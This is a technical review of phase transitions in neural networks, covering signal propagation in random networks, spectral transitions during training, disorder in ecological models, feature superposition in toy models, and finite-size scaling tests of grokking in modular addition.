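The transition in neural networks that determines whether a signal survives passage through many layers does have a well-understood field. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025) examined this transition in untrained networks. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called its bias, then passes the total through tanh, a function that flattens out for large values. The weights and biases are random, with variances *σ_w²/N* and *σ_b²*, where *N* is the number of units per layer. The order parameter is the signal strength, √*q*, where *q* is the average squared input to a unit deep in the network.

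For small signals in a very wide network, expanding tanh gives the steady value of *q*:

2σ_w² q² − (σ_w² − 1) q = σ_b²

Without biases, the signal decays to zero when *σ_w²* is below 1. Above 1, *q* settles at (*σ_w²* − 1)/(2*σ_w²*), so the curve of *q* against *σ_w²* has a kink at 1 and the transition is continuous. Any nonzero bias variance removes the kink. At *σ_w²* = 1, *q* then settles at *σ_b*/√2, which is about 0.007 for a bias variance of 0.0001. A network without biases would reach that value only at *σ_w²* ≈ 1.014.

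Ghavasieh and colleagues compare the biases to an external field. The biases round the transition, but not by the Imry–Ma mechanism. Although the biases are random and average to zero, *q* measures squared size, so positive and negative biases both increase it. Their variance therefore acts like the uniform field *H* rather than the disorder *R*. A magnet without disorder loses its kink in the same way when it cools through its critical temperature in a uniform field.

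The same biases leave another transition sharp. Deep networks also have an "edge of chaos", the boundary between settings where different inputs become more alike from layer to layer and settings where similar inputs drift apart. The order parameter for this transition is the correlation between two inputs. The number of layers over which a network preserves information about this correlation diverges along a curve of weight and bias variances, including settings where the signal strength has no kink. Whether randomness has rounded a transition in such a network therefore depends on which order parameter is used.

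The rounded transition seems to matter more for training. Ghavasieh and colleagues trained networks with 300 layers of 300 units to recognise handwritten digits. The settings that worked followed the peak in the signal's sensitivity to the weight variance, and this peak becomes lower as the bias variance grows. The range of workable settings also narrowed, and at a bias variance of about 0.006 the networks no longer learned the task. Across bias variances, the position of the peak correlated at 0.98 with the point where training began to work, and at 0.99 on a second dataset of small photographs. This is good evidence about where to start training, but not about whether a jump during training would survive disorder. Ghavasieh and colleagues do not generally expect trained networks to stay near the critical point.

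### A signal that separates from random weights

In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) studied a transition that happens during training. Their basic model is a linear student, a single matrix of weights *W* that learns to copy a teacher matrix containing one pattern. The order parameter comes from the eigenvalues of *WW*ᵀ, which measure how strongly *W* responds in different directions. At the start, the weights are random and the eigenvalues fill a continuous band with a sharp upper edge. Learning adds a signal in one direction, and the signal's eigenvalue can eventually detach from the band. This is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition.

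With unlimited data, a training step of size *ε* multiplies the student's old weights by 1 − *ε* and adds *ε* times the teacher's. The random part of the weights thus shrinks while the signal grows. If *σ²* is the current variance scale of the random part, *θ²* the strength of the signal and *r* the ratio of outputs to inputs, the eigenvalue detaches when

θ² > σ²(√r + r)

For step sizes below 1, this happens at step

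t_c = ln(1 + r^(1/4) σ_W) / (−ln(1 − ε))

where *σ_W* sets the size of the random starting weights. Take *r* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.01. With *σ_W* = 1 the signal separates at about step 61, with *σ_W* = 2 at about step 98, and with *σ_W* = 10 at about step 223. More initial disorder delays the transition, but only logarithmically, and never prevents it.

The randomness of the weights also does not blur the transition when the weight matrix is very large. The matrix's leading direction has no overlap with the teacher's pattern before the threshold, and the squared overlap then grows from zero without a jump. In the example with *σ_W* = 1, it is about 0.36 at step 70 and 0.81 at step 100. The edge of the band stays well defined because it depends on all the weights together, and the randomness of individual weights averages out. In a matrix of finite size, the transition is somewhat blurred.

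The student's error falls smoothly from the first step, with no kink at step 61. The learning signal had been growing from the start but became visible in the leading direction only when it exceeded the random background.

Limited data adds another kind of disorder, because a finite sample of inputs has accidental correlations. Park and colleagues analyzed this for a single training step, holding the number of examples per input dimension constant as the matrices grew. The correlations changed the shape of the random band, moved the threshold, and narrowed the range of step sizes that gave a detached eigenvalue. With one example per dimension, this range was quite small. But the threshold was still sharp in the limit of large matrices, and simulations with 12,800 outputs matched the predicted curves. In this model, disorder from the starting weights and the data moves the transition without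 rounding it.

It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary networks. Park and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces, using many combinations of step size and initial weight variance. In the region with the lowest test error, runs with different seeds learned similar leading directions. In the theory's disordered region, the directions were no more similar than expected by chance. This supports the idea that a signal emerges from random weights, but an error map for one network does not show that the boundaries are sharp. The theory also mostly leaves out gradient noise, because Park and colleagues could analyze small batches only near the end of training and with strong approximations.

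### Noise and abrupt shifts in ecosystems

Ecological models are another test of how randomness affects systems away from equilibrium. In these models, a population can die out but cannot restart from nothing, so there is no free energy to minimise and the usual form of the Imry–Ma argument does not apply.

In *Quenched disorder forbids discontinuous transitions in non-equilibrium low-dimensional systems*, Villa Martín, Bonachela and Muñoz (2014) found that disorder made an abrupt transition continuous in a system out of equilibrium, as the theory for equilibrium systems would predict. They simulated organisms on a two-dimensional grid, where an organism needs a neighbour to reproduce. When every site had the same death probability, the population collapsed from about 60% occupancy to zero as that probability passed roughly 0.073. Close to this value, a 256 × 256 grid could end up either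 well populated or empty, depending on how many organisms it started with. They then gave each site its own fixed death probability, between zero and twice the average. The transition became continuous, and near it, at an average of 0.0765, every starting density led to the same small population.

*Eluding catastrophic shifts* (2015), a follow-up by Villa Martín, Bonachela and colleagues aimed at real ecosystems, argues that this kind of randomness can make a catastrophic shift smooth and easily reversible. A Pacific Standard article about the work, *How to See Disaster Coming*, gives rainfall and the distribution of plants as examples, and adds that randomness makes abrupt shifts less likely but doesn't rule them out. The 2014 result has at least one exception, stated in the title of a 2019 paper, *Discontinuous transitions can survive to quenched disorder in a 2-dimensional nonequilibrium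 system*. For systems out of equilibrium, there seems to be no rule as general as Aizenman and Wehr's.

In *Demographic noise can promote abrupt transitions in ecological systems*, Majumder, Das and colleagues (2021) found that the randomness of individual births and deaths can have the opposite effect, making a gradual transition abrupt. In their model, an infinitely large, well-mixed population whose members do not help one another declines continuously to zero as conditions worsen. In a finite population of *N* sites, chance adds fluctuations proportional to 1/√*N*, and they calculated that the population then has two stable states with an abrupt shift between them. Simulations on a 16 × 16 grid produced two clusters of outcomes, one empty and one populated, over a range of birth rates. On a 128 × 128 grid, the clusters merged and the decline was gradual.

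These findings are compatible because the two studies used different kinds of randomness. Villa Martín and colleagues fixed the randomness in place in a large spatial system, so each region could settle into the state its local conditions favoured. Majumder and colleagues redrew it at every event, and its effect faded as the system grew. They suspect that interactions between neighbouring sites caused the smoothing that earlier ecological models had attributed to noise. A densely connected layer has no neighbouring sites, so if they are right, gradient noise may not smooth a jump in a network the way noise seemed to in those models.

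Their small grids also make it harder to use two clusters as a test for a jump. Extinction is permanent in the model, so a small population that dies out by chance stays in the empty cluster even under conditions that a larger one would survive.

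## Does feature packing still change abruptly when features differ and models are large?

Features that share dimensions usually compete, unlike the atoms of the random-field magnet. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a small network in *Toy Models of Superposition* that makes this competition easy to examine. Much of the later work on superposition uses some version of this network.

### A network that only stores features

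The network receives a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into *m* hidden numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged, and *b* contains one bias per feature. Each feature has a column of *W*, which gives its direction in the hidden space. The column's length is near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if the network drops it. Training minimises the squared difference between input and output, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

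A dropped feature adds its whole variance to the loss. A feature whose direction overlaps with others instead causes interference, which means that when it is active, it also changes the outputs for those features. ReLU removes negative interference, so two features can share a dimension with little added loss by pointing in opposite directions. They then interfere only when both are active, which seldom happens if the features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

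For two features and one dimension, we can work out the losses by hand. Suppose that both features are equally important and that each is active with probability *p*. If the network drops one, its best guess for that feature is the average, and the loss is the feature's variance. If the features point in opposite directions, both outputs are wrong by the smaller of the two values whenever both features are active. This gives

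loss with one feature dropped = p/3 − p²/4

loss with a shared dimension = p²/3

| Probability *p* that a feature is active | Loss with one feature dropped | Loss with a shared dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 0.6 | 0.110 | 0.120 |
| 0.4 | 0.093 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The two curves cross at *p* = 4/7, or about 0.57. When *p* falls below this value, the second feature's weight in the best network jumps from 0 to −1, so the transition is first-order. If the second feature is one-tenth as important as the first, the jump moves to *p* = 0.16.

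Elhage and colleagues calculated a phase diagram of this kind, with sparsity on one axis and the second feature's relative importance on the other. They also trained ten networks for each combination of the two. Both methods gave the same three regions: the network drops the second feature, stores it in a shared dimension, or gives it its own dimension.

### One odd feature out of five

Larger networks allow more arrangements. When Elhage and colleagues stored identical features in 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups, each at right angles to the others. Some groups were pairs pointing in opposite directions, and others were triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra. A feature in a pair takes up half a dimension, one in a triangle two-thirds and one in a pentagon two-fifths. The values for individual features clustered at these fractions.

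They then tested what happens when one feature differs from the rest. Five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon. The other four features moved away from the fifth as it became more frequent and closed in as it became rarer. The pentagon stretched smoothly until the fifth feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, when the best arrangement switched to two pairs of opposite features, with the fifth dropped.

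Each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the switch happens where the two curves cross, as in the two-feature network. Training often ended in the arrangement with the higher loss, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. Training only one network at each frequency would probably produce a mixture of pentagons and pairs around the crossing point instead of a clean jump.

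This experiment shows that feature packing can still switch abruptly when one feature differs from the rest, but varying one feature's frequency is more like adjusting a control parameter than adding quenched disorder. If all five frequencies varied at random, the switch would presumably happen at a different point for each set of frequencies, and the average over many sets would look smooth.

A change can also spread over a range of activation rates when all the features are alike. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues stored six features in two dimensions, as three pairs whose members always became active together. When the features were active less than about 5% of the time, the network represented all six. As they became more frequent, the pairs collapsed one at a time, and the network kept only the combined signal of each collapsed pair. One pair had collapsed at activation rates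 of about 5% to 15%, two at 15% to 20%, and all three above 25%.

The three pairs were statistically identical, so disorder cannot explain why they switched separately. Competition between them is a more likely reason, because once one pair has collapsed, the others have more room and so gain less from collapsing.

### Adding data and training for longer

The pentagon-to-hexagon transition of Chen and colleagues, which happens in the Bayesian posterior as the amount of data grows, is also a crossing of two curves. They studied the limit in which exactly one feature is active at a time. In two dimensions, they proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero in every direction. The posterior favours the polygon with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

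F ≈ NL + λ log N + c

where *N* is the number of training examples, *L* is the polygon's loss and *c* is roughly constant. The coefficient *λ* measures complexity, and is lower when more of the nearby weight settings give the same loss.

For six features, the pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a *λ* of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a *λ* of 8.5. The hexagon's *λ* is 1.5 higher because it fixes three more numbers (the two coordinates of the sixth direction and its bias), each of which adds one half. The loss term grows in proportion to the number of examples, *N*, but the complexity term grows only logarithmically, so the hexagon becomes the better state once *N* is large enough. The formula predicts the switch at about 600 examples, close to where Chen and colleagues found it by sampling the posterior.

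Ordinary training passes through some of the same polygons. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples in batches of 20, starting near a four-cornered arrangement. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly, and the plateaus matched the losses they had calculated for the critical points. Some runs moved from four corners to five, but none went on to six, even though 1,000 examples is well past the point at which the posterior favours the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step from five to six may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment.

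The steps remained clearly visible despite the gradient noise from these small batches. But the main experiments used a single batch size, so they do not show how much noise the steps can withstand.

Elhage and colleagues saw similar steps in a network with many more features. Individual features jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another during training, and the loss dropped at the same moments. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models are made up of many such jumps.

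### Ten thousand features

In a wide network, each feature can overlap slightly with thousands of others, so the crossings between small polygons may no longer matter. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model at this scale, mostly with 10,000 features. All features were equally important and, in the first experiments, equally frequent. They used the width *m* as the control parameter and trained on new data at every step, without weight decay.

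They counted the represented features with the participation ratio

r = (Σ sᵢ²)² / Σ sᵢ⁴

where *sᵢ* is the length of feature *i*'s direction. If *k* features have equal lengths and the rest have length zero, *r* equals *k*, so *r/n* is the share of features that the network represents.

With an average of 50 active features per input, narrow networks divided the identical features into two groups, one with lengths of order 1 and one with lengths near zero. The first group was larger in wider networks, and the second disappeared at a critical width *m\**. The share of features in the first group, *r/n*, reached 1 without a jump, so the transition from partial to full representation was continuous. The share of dropped features, 1 − *r/n*, falls continuously to zero at *m\**, as the magnetisation of iron does at its critical temperature.

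Each feature is therefore still either in or out, as in the small networks, but the total no longer jumps. The theory of Guo and colleagues makes it fairly clear why. Let *ρ* be the share of features represented and *A* the loss from dropping all of them. The features that remain dropped cost *A*(1 − *ρ*). Each represented feature suffers interference in proportion to the number of others, so the total cost of interference grows as *ρ*². For many active features that are still a tiny fraction of the total, their result amounts to

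L(ρ) = A(1 − ρ) + A(m\*/2m)ρ²

This curve has a single well, at *ρ* = *m/m\**. As the network widens, the well moves right and reaches *ρ* = 1 at the critical width. A first-order jump would need two wells, but competition between features produces only one.

The critical width in this approximation is

m\* ≈ E ln(n/E)

where *E* is the average number of active features. With 50 active features out of 10,000, this gives about 265 dimensions. That is roughly right for the trained networks, which represented every feature at widths of 350 and above. Doubling the total number of features would add only about 35 dimensions, whereas doubling the number of active features would nearly double the critical width.

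The formula for *L* also implies that the loss and its slope are continuous at *m\**, and that only the curvature jumps there. The transition would therefore be easy to miss in a plot of the loss alone.

The evidence that this is a true transition rather than a crossover is mostly theoretical. Guo and colleagues' phase diagrams all use 10,000 features, so they do not directly show that the corner at *m\** sharpens as the system grows.

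Differences between runs are also inconclusive. Physicists expect the order parameter to fluctuate more near a continuous transition. Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten seeds, and the variation in *r/n* was too small to see in their main plots. It increased only mildly below the transition, and the relative variation in the loss did not peak near the transition. They did not try to locate the critical point precisely, so they could have missed a narrow peak.

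Repeated training runs of the five-feature network often ended in different arrangements, but with 10,000 features, the choice of seed hardly affects how many features the network represents.

### When some features are much rarer than others

To make the features unequal, Guo and colleagues set the probability that feature *i* is active to

pᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

with features ranked from most to least frequent. At *α* = 0 all features are equally frequent. With 10,000 features, the most frequent is about 6 times as frequent as the rarest at *α* = 0.2, 10,000 times at *α* = 1, and 100 million times at *α* = 2.

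Moderate inequality in feature frequency shifts the transition to larger widths. Frequent features are represented first and the rarest last, because representing a rare feature removes little error. The loss also falls, because frequent features take up more room and suffer less interference. Even with identical features, the total changed continuously, so there was no collective jump for differences in frequency to smooth out.

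Stronger inequality between features removes the transition. In narrow networks, the lengths of the feature directions form two clear bands when *α* is small, and the bands move closer together as *α* grows. Guo and colleagues judge that the transition remains well defined up to an *α* of about 1. By *α* = 2 the bands have merged, and the lengths decline gradually with rank, with no boundary between represented and dropped features.

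The limit of about 1 is approximate. It comes from networks with an average of only one active feature per input, where the theory is least reliable because it assumes many active features. With 50 active features out of 10,000, *α* cannot exceed 0.70, because the most frequent feature would need a probability of being active above 1.

The limit matters because natural language lies close to it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reports a measured exponent close to 1 for tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. More abstract features could have a different distribution.

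### How the loss falls with width

Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control how many features the toy model represents. Positive values shrink the feature directions, while negative values push each direction towards length 1. As weight decay went from strongly positive to strongly negative, the share of features represented rose smoothly from roughly *m/n*, or one feature per dimension, to nearly 1. Weight decay had this effect across a range of frequency distributions.

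The lengths again clustered near 0 and 1, so most individual features were either represented or left out, while the total changed gradually. But Liu and colleagues used weight decay as a tool and did not examine whether the change has a jump or a corner that sharpens with model size.

The two ends of this range have different scaling laws. With few features represented, most of the loss comes from the dropped ones:

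L ≈ (4/3) Σ pᵢ, summed over the dropped features

How quickly the loss falls with width then depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. In the ideal case of one feature per dimension and *α* above 1, the loss is proportional to *m*^(−(*α*−1)). At *α* = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 13%.

When the network represents every feature, the loss comes from overlaps between directions. If many directions are well spread in *m* dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is about 1/*m*, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss. This holds for many frequency distributions, but the loss falls faster for exponents above about 1.5. The theory of Guo and colleagues connects the two cases, with a loss that depends only weakly on *m* below the critical width and falls as 1/*m* well above it.

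Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the part of the loss that depends on model size as a power of the width *m* and obtained an exponent of −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the −1 they expected. The squared overlaps between token directions also fell roughly as 1/*m*. They conclude that language models represent all their tokens in superposition. The exponent alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the wider models are also deeper, and depth lowers the loss too.

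If they are right, widening a current language model would not take it through the partial-to-full transition, at least for tokens. Current models could still be too narrow to represent rare or abstract features. Guo and colleagues also cite evidence from Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. Below a critical width proportional to *E* log(*n/E*), the networks' loss levelled off at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features.

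### Noise, dropout and correlated features

No one seems to have published a test of whether a switch between arrangements stays abrupt when random noise disturbs the hidden layer. Noise redrawn at every step changes the average loss of each arrangement, so we expect it to move the crossing points. Depending on its strength, it might also merge the two wells. The closest experiments measure how many features survive a disturbance, not how sharply they disappear.

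Dropout, one such disturbance, switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to break a layer's activity into separate features. They then estimated the effective number of features from how evenly the activity was spread among them. Dropout systematically reduced this number. Earlier work had suggested that this kind of noise makes networks spread each feature redundantly over several units. Bereska and colleagues think dropout instead limits capacity, much as reducing the width would.

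Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained the toy model on inputs with small changes chosen to increase its error. These worst-case changes may not behave like random noise. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, networks trained this way dropped more features than normally trained networks at all four sparsity levels tested.

In a second experiment, 30 features had strong signals and 70 had signals 30 times weaker. The network dropped exactly the 70 weak features every time, whereas ordinary training kept all 100 at the two sparsest settings. The split between kept and dropped features was so sharp partly because no features had intermediate strength. Elimadi also used only one relative size of disturbance, so the experiment cannot show whether the weak features would disappear together or gradually as the disturbance grew.

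The effect may not be general. Bereska and colleagues found that training on worst-case inputs can increase the effective number of features when the task is simple and the network has plenty of capacity, but that it reduced the number for harder tasks or smaller networks.

Correlations between features have received somewhat more attention. Guo and colleagues kept all features interchangeable but made the number of active features vary more from input to input. The average was 20, and they raised the variance from about 20, its value for independent features, to as much as 200. The transition still occurred, but at larger widths. They expect different behaviour under much stronger correlation, because features that always become active together could share a single direction.

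In real data, correlations also link particular features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference between such features can be helpful. For example, "December" can help reconstruct "Christmas", and the months of the year form a circle. In such a group, representing one feature could make the next easier to represent, so the coupling would have the same sign as in the random-field magnet. The network could in principle start representing the whole group in a single jump, even if the total number of features it represents changes continuously.

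## Is grokking a true transition or only a steep curve?

A modular-addition network singles out the right answer only by combining its waves, so grokking is a natural place to look for a collective jump. Researchers have described grokking as a first-order transition, a continuous transition, and the slow relaxation of a glass. A steep curve at a single size is compatible with all three, and also with a smooth crossover.

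### How a network adds on a clock

Let *p* be the number of hours on the clock, called the order of the group. The network trains on a fraction *f* of the *p*² ordered pairs of numbers.

The periodic solution is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Each unit has a weight for every possible first number *a* and another for every possible second number *b*. It adds the two weights that apply and squares the result. If the weights follow a wave of frequency *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, where *k* is a whole number, the unit's output is

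(cos wa + cos wb)² = cos² wa + cos² wb + cos w(a + b) + cos w(a − b)

The third term depends only on *a* + *b* and repeats every *p* hours, so on a 97-hour clock it has the same value for 3 + 5 and 50 + 55. Other units, whose waves start at different points on the clock, can cancel the remaining terms.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily find this solution just because it exists. It traces the choice of frequencies to the statistics of the training pairs, which determine the largest terms in the gradient. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the network memorises first, and weight decay then removes leftover noise and refines the features into a few clean waves.

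### A first-order transition among hidden units

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a free-energy curve for this squaring network. They assumed that training includes random noise and runs until the distribution of weights stops changing. Their order parameter *Φ* is the squared strength of one frequency in one hidden unit's weights. When *p* is prime, multiplying every number on the clock by the same factor can turn any frequency into any other without changing the task, so one curve covers them all. Apart from a constant factor, it is

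F(Φ) = Φ − ua²Φ² + (γ/3)Φ³

Here *a* is the share of the target that the network has not yet learned, and *u* increases as the noise falls. The first term penalises large weights, and the second favours weights that reduce the error. The third is an additional penalty of strength *γ*. Rubin and colleagues chose this penalty partly because it makes the problem solvable.

At first, *a* is close to 1. While *ua*² is small, the best state is *Φ* = 0, where the unit does not respond to the frequency. A second well, at *Φ* = √(3/*γ*), becomes equally deep when *ua*² reaches 2√(*γ*/3), and units start to switch to it. Each unit that switches reduces *a*, which makes the second well shallower again, so only enough units switch to keep the two wells equally deep, whereas in a simple first-order transition every unit would switch. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to vapour under compression,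 where droplets form a few at a time because each one relieves the pressure.

For *p* = 401, they calculated that the mixed phase begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range, *a* falls from about 1 to about 0.7. Each hidden unit therefore jumps, but the formula implies that the network's total error declines steadily, with an abrupt change in slope at each end of the mixed phase. In the wide superposition networks of Guo and colleagues, each feature was also either represented or left out, while the total changed continuously.

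These results for modular addition come from solving equations for a network that sees all *p*² pairs, so there is no test set. They describe the final state of training rather than the delay. Rubin and colleagues also trained networks on another task, where the target was the sum of a linear part and a smaller cubic part. The onset of learning the cubic part became sharper as the networks, inputs and datasets grew together. Learning the linear part also helped the networks learn the cubic part. With 150 inputs, 3,000 examples were enough, whereas a network with fixed features would need about 500,000.

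### Critical exponents in a simple classifier

In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024) found a continuous transition in exactly solvable models. They left out feature learning and trained only a final classifier to separate two classes of points with a gap between them. Their order parameter is the test error over infinitely many points, and their control parameter is the training time *t*.

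In the simplest model the points lie on a line, and the classifier's boundary drifts towards its final position. The test error becomes exactly zero when the boundary enters the gap, at a time *t₀*. Shortly before that,

test error ∝ (t₀ − t)^β

The power *β* is a critical exponent, which describes how an order parameter vanishes at a continuous transition. It equals 1 for points on a line and (*D* + 1)/2 for points spread evenly through balls in *D* dimensions. In ten dimensions, *β* is 5.5, so the error falls by a factor of about 45 whenever the remaining time halves. This curve has a singularity, but it approaches zero too gently to be called a jump.

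The exponents reflect how the points thin out at the edge of each class, and have little to do with many features switching together. These models also do not grok on typical datasets. Žunkovič and Ilievski had to move the training points away from the boundary to produce a long delay.

They then trained a classifier on a more realistic task, predicting a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. With randomly chosen features, the transition was continuous, with exponents between 0.72 and 0.86. With features that recorded exactly the states of the two neighbours, the average test error dropped by 1/4 in a single jump. The order of the transition therefore depended on the features, which are fixed in these models but which a grokking network has to learn.

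### Slow relaxation without a barrier

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for the barrier that a first-order transition would normally imply. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on half of the pairs for *p* = 67. They estimated the entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. Their sampling method records the combinations of loss and accuracy it has visited and steers away from them, so it also reaches rare ones.

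A barrier would appear as a region with very few weight settings between memorisation and generalisation. No such region appeared for modular addition, or for the harder task of computing *x*² + *y* with the same modulus. At low training loss, most weight settings gave networks that generalise. The test accuracy with the highest entropy, meaning the most weight settings, also changed continuously with the training loss.

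Zhang and colleagues compare memorisation to the formation of glass. A liquid that cools too quickly has no time to crystallise, and its atoms then rearrange very slowly. In their account, training lowers the loss so quickly that the network ends up at parameter settings that memorise the data, where the gradients are tiny. Zhang and colleagues removed most of the delay with an optimiser that explores more widely. With it, the network generalised after about 2,000 steps, roughly as many as standard training needed. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) builds on this account. By contrast, *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the delay to a metastable phase that the network leaves only with the help of noise.

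Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition and that their results overturn those of Rubin and colleagues. That seems too strong. They acknowledge that the two studies used different networks and data. Their map has only two coordinates, loss and accuracy, so it can miss a barrier in other directions. They also kept the amount of training data fixed, and a system can relax slowly without a barrier at one value of a control parameter and still have a transition at another.

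### Making the clock larger

Bi and colleagues tested for such a transition in March 2026, using *p* as the system size and the training fraction *f* as the control parameter. In their first sweep, they trained a two-layer transformer for 13 primes between 53 and 251 and 10 fractions between 0.15 and 0.80, with 50 seeds per combination, for a total of 6,500 runs for addition alone. A second sweep covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, again with 50 seeds per combination.

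To calculate their order parameter, they recorded the network's representations of pairs outside the training set and found the directions along which these vary most. If *λ₁*, *λ₂* and so on are the variances along these directions, from largest to smallest, then

m = ln[(λ₁ + … + λ₅) / (λ₆ + … + λ₁₂₈)]

For example, *m* is about 2.2 if the first five directions hold 90% of the variance. A few clean waves concentrate the variance and raise *m*. The cutoff of five is somewhat arbitrary. A cutoff of three led to the same conclusion, but a cutoff of ten weakened it. The weaker result at ten is a slight problem because each wave needs two directions, one for its sine and one for its cosine, so a network with five frequencies would use ten.

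For small primes, *m* rose gradually as the training fraction increased. For larger primes, the rise was steeper and stayed near the same fraction. We would expect this pattern from a rounded transition that sharpens with size.

It is less clear that *p* is a proper measure of size. A larger *p* makes the same kind of task larger, whereas a wider network is a different model. But the width stayed at 128 throughout. The network could give every number its own dimension for nine of the 13 primes in the first sweep, which are smaller than 128, but numbers have to share dimensions for all six primes in the second sweep, which are larger. In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, the transition becomes perfectly sharp only if the width grows as the fourth power of *p*, so doubling *p* requires 16 times as many hidden units. Bi and colleagues therefore did not approach that limit, and they warn that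 the network's capacity could become the bottleneck at much larger *p*.

The limit on training time is a further complication. Every run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 pairs each, which at *f* = 0.4 is about 18,000 passes through the training data for *p* = 53 but only about 325 for *p* = 397. Some runs near the boundary may have ended before they could grok, since one of Manir and Rupa's runs needed 212,000 steps to do so. If so, the boundary partly marks where grokking becomes too slow to observe, which would also fit the glass account.

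Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, enlarged the network instead of the task and measured how far a disturbance in the gradient spreads at eight network widths. The exponent relating this spread to network size rose from 0.90 before the networks learned the task to 1.20 afterwards. However, the task had only four examples, and Wang used them for both training and testing, so the experiment contained no delayed generalisation.

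### Do the curves cross at one point?

The Binder cumulant is a standard tool for locating a transition from systems of different sizes. It compares two averages of the order parameter:

U₄ = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets denote an average over samples, which for Bi and colleagues were the 50 seeds. The value depends on the shape of the distribution:

| Distribution of *m* | *U₄* |
|---|---|
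| Bell curve centred on zero | 0 |
| Half the samples at +1, half at −1 | 0.67 |
| All samples close to one positive value | about 0.67 |
| Exponential distribution, with one peak and a long tail | −1 |
| 90% of samples at zero, 10% at one positive value | −2.3 |

A magnet has the first distribution above its critical temperature and the second well below it. In larger magnets, *U₄* is closer to 0 above the critical temperature and closer to 0.67 below it, so the curves for different sizes cross near that temperature. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) notes that the lack of a common crossing can indicate a crossover.

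In Bi and colleagues' first sweep, the curves crossed near *f* = 0.39, with a spread of 0.057 between pairs of sizes. In the second, the curves crossed near 0.418, with a spread of 0.019. The crossing point did not drift significantly with size in either sweep. The curves for subtraction and multiplication also crossed, at somewhat higher fractions.

This is decent evidence for a common boundary, but a crossing is weaker evidence here than in a magnet. Unlike magnetisation, *m* does not take positive and negative values symmetrically. When all seeds give similar positive values, *U₄* is close to 0.67. It is therefore close to 0.67 on both sides of the boundary and dips in between, where the seeds disagree. Curves with dips of different widths and depths can easily cross. Bi and colleagues also used only the main group of crossings instead of averaging all of them.

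They argue that crossings are still meaningful without the magnet's symmetry if one scaling formula describes all sizes, but they could not confirm such a formula. Their estimates of the exponent that controls how quickly the transition sharpens ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on which sizes they compared.

### Do the fluctuations keep growing?

A magnet's susceptibility measures how strongly its magnetisation responds to a small external field. In equilibrium, it is proportional to the number of atoms times the variance of the average magnetisation. As the magnet gets larger, the peak susceptibility grows as a power of its size at a continuous transition but levels off at a crossover.

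*Phase Transitions in Attention* describes a crossover in a simplified attention layer. As the amount of data increases, the layer shifts rapidly but smoothly from pooling its inputs evenly to copying particular ones.

Bi and colleagues defined a susceptibility as the number of seeds times the variance of *m* across seeds. They took its highest value for each prime and fitted two formulas to these peaks, a power law in *p* and a curve proportional to 1 − e^(−*bp*), which levels off. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is based on a fit's squared error and number of adjustable parameters. The power law had the better AIC, by 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second.

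Both formulas have two parameters, so the comparison depends only on their errors. With one peak per prime, the AIC differences imply that the levelling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the first sweep and about 16 times in the second. Both differences are substantial, but the second comes from only six points, and the largest prime in either sweep is less than eight times the smallest.

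The levelling curve is also easy to rule out, because it rises most steeply at the smallest *p* and so cannot fit peaks that grow slowly at first, then faster, and eventually level off. Bi and colleagues describe it as a simple alternative and do not claim to have excluded every kind of crossover.

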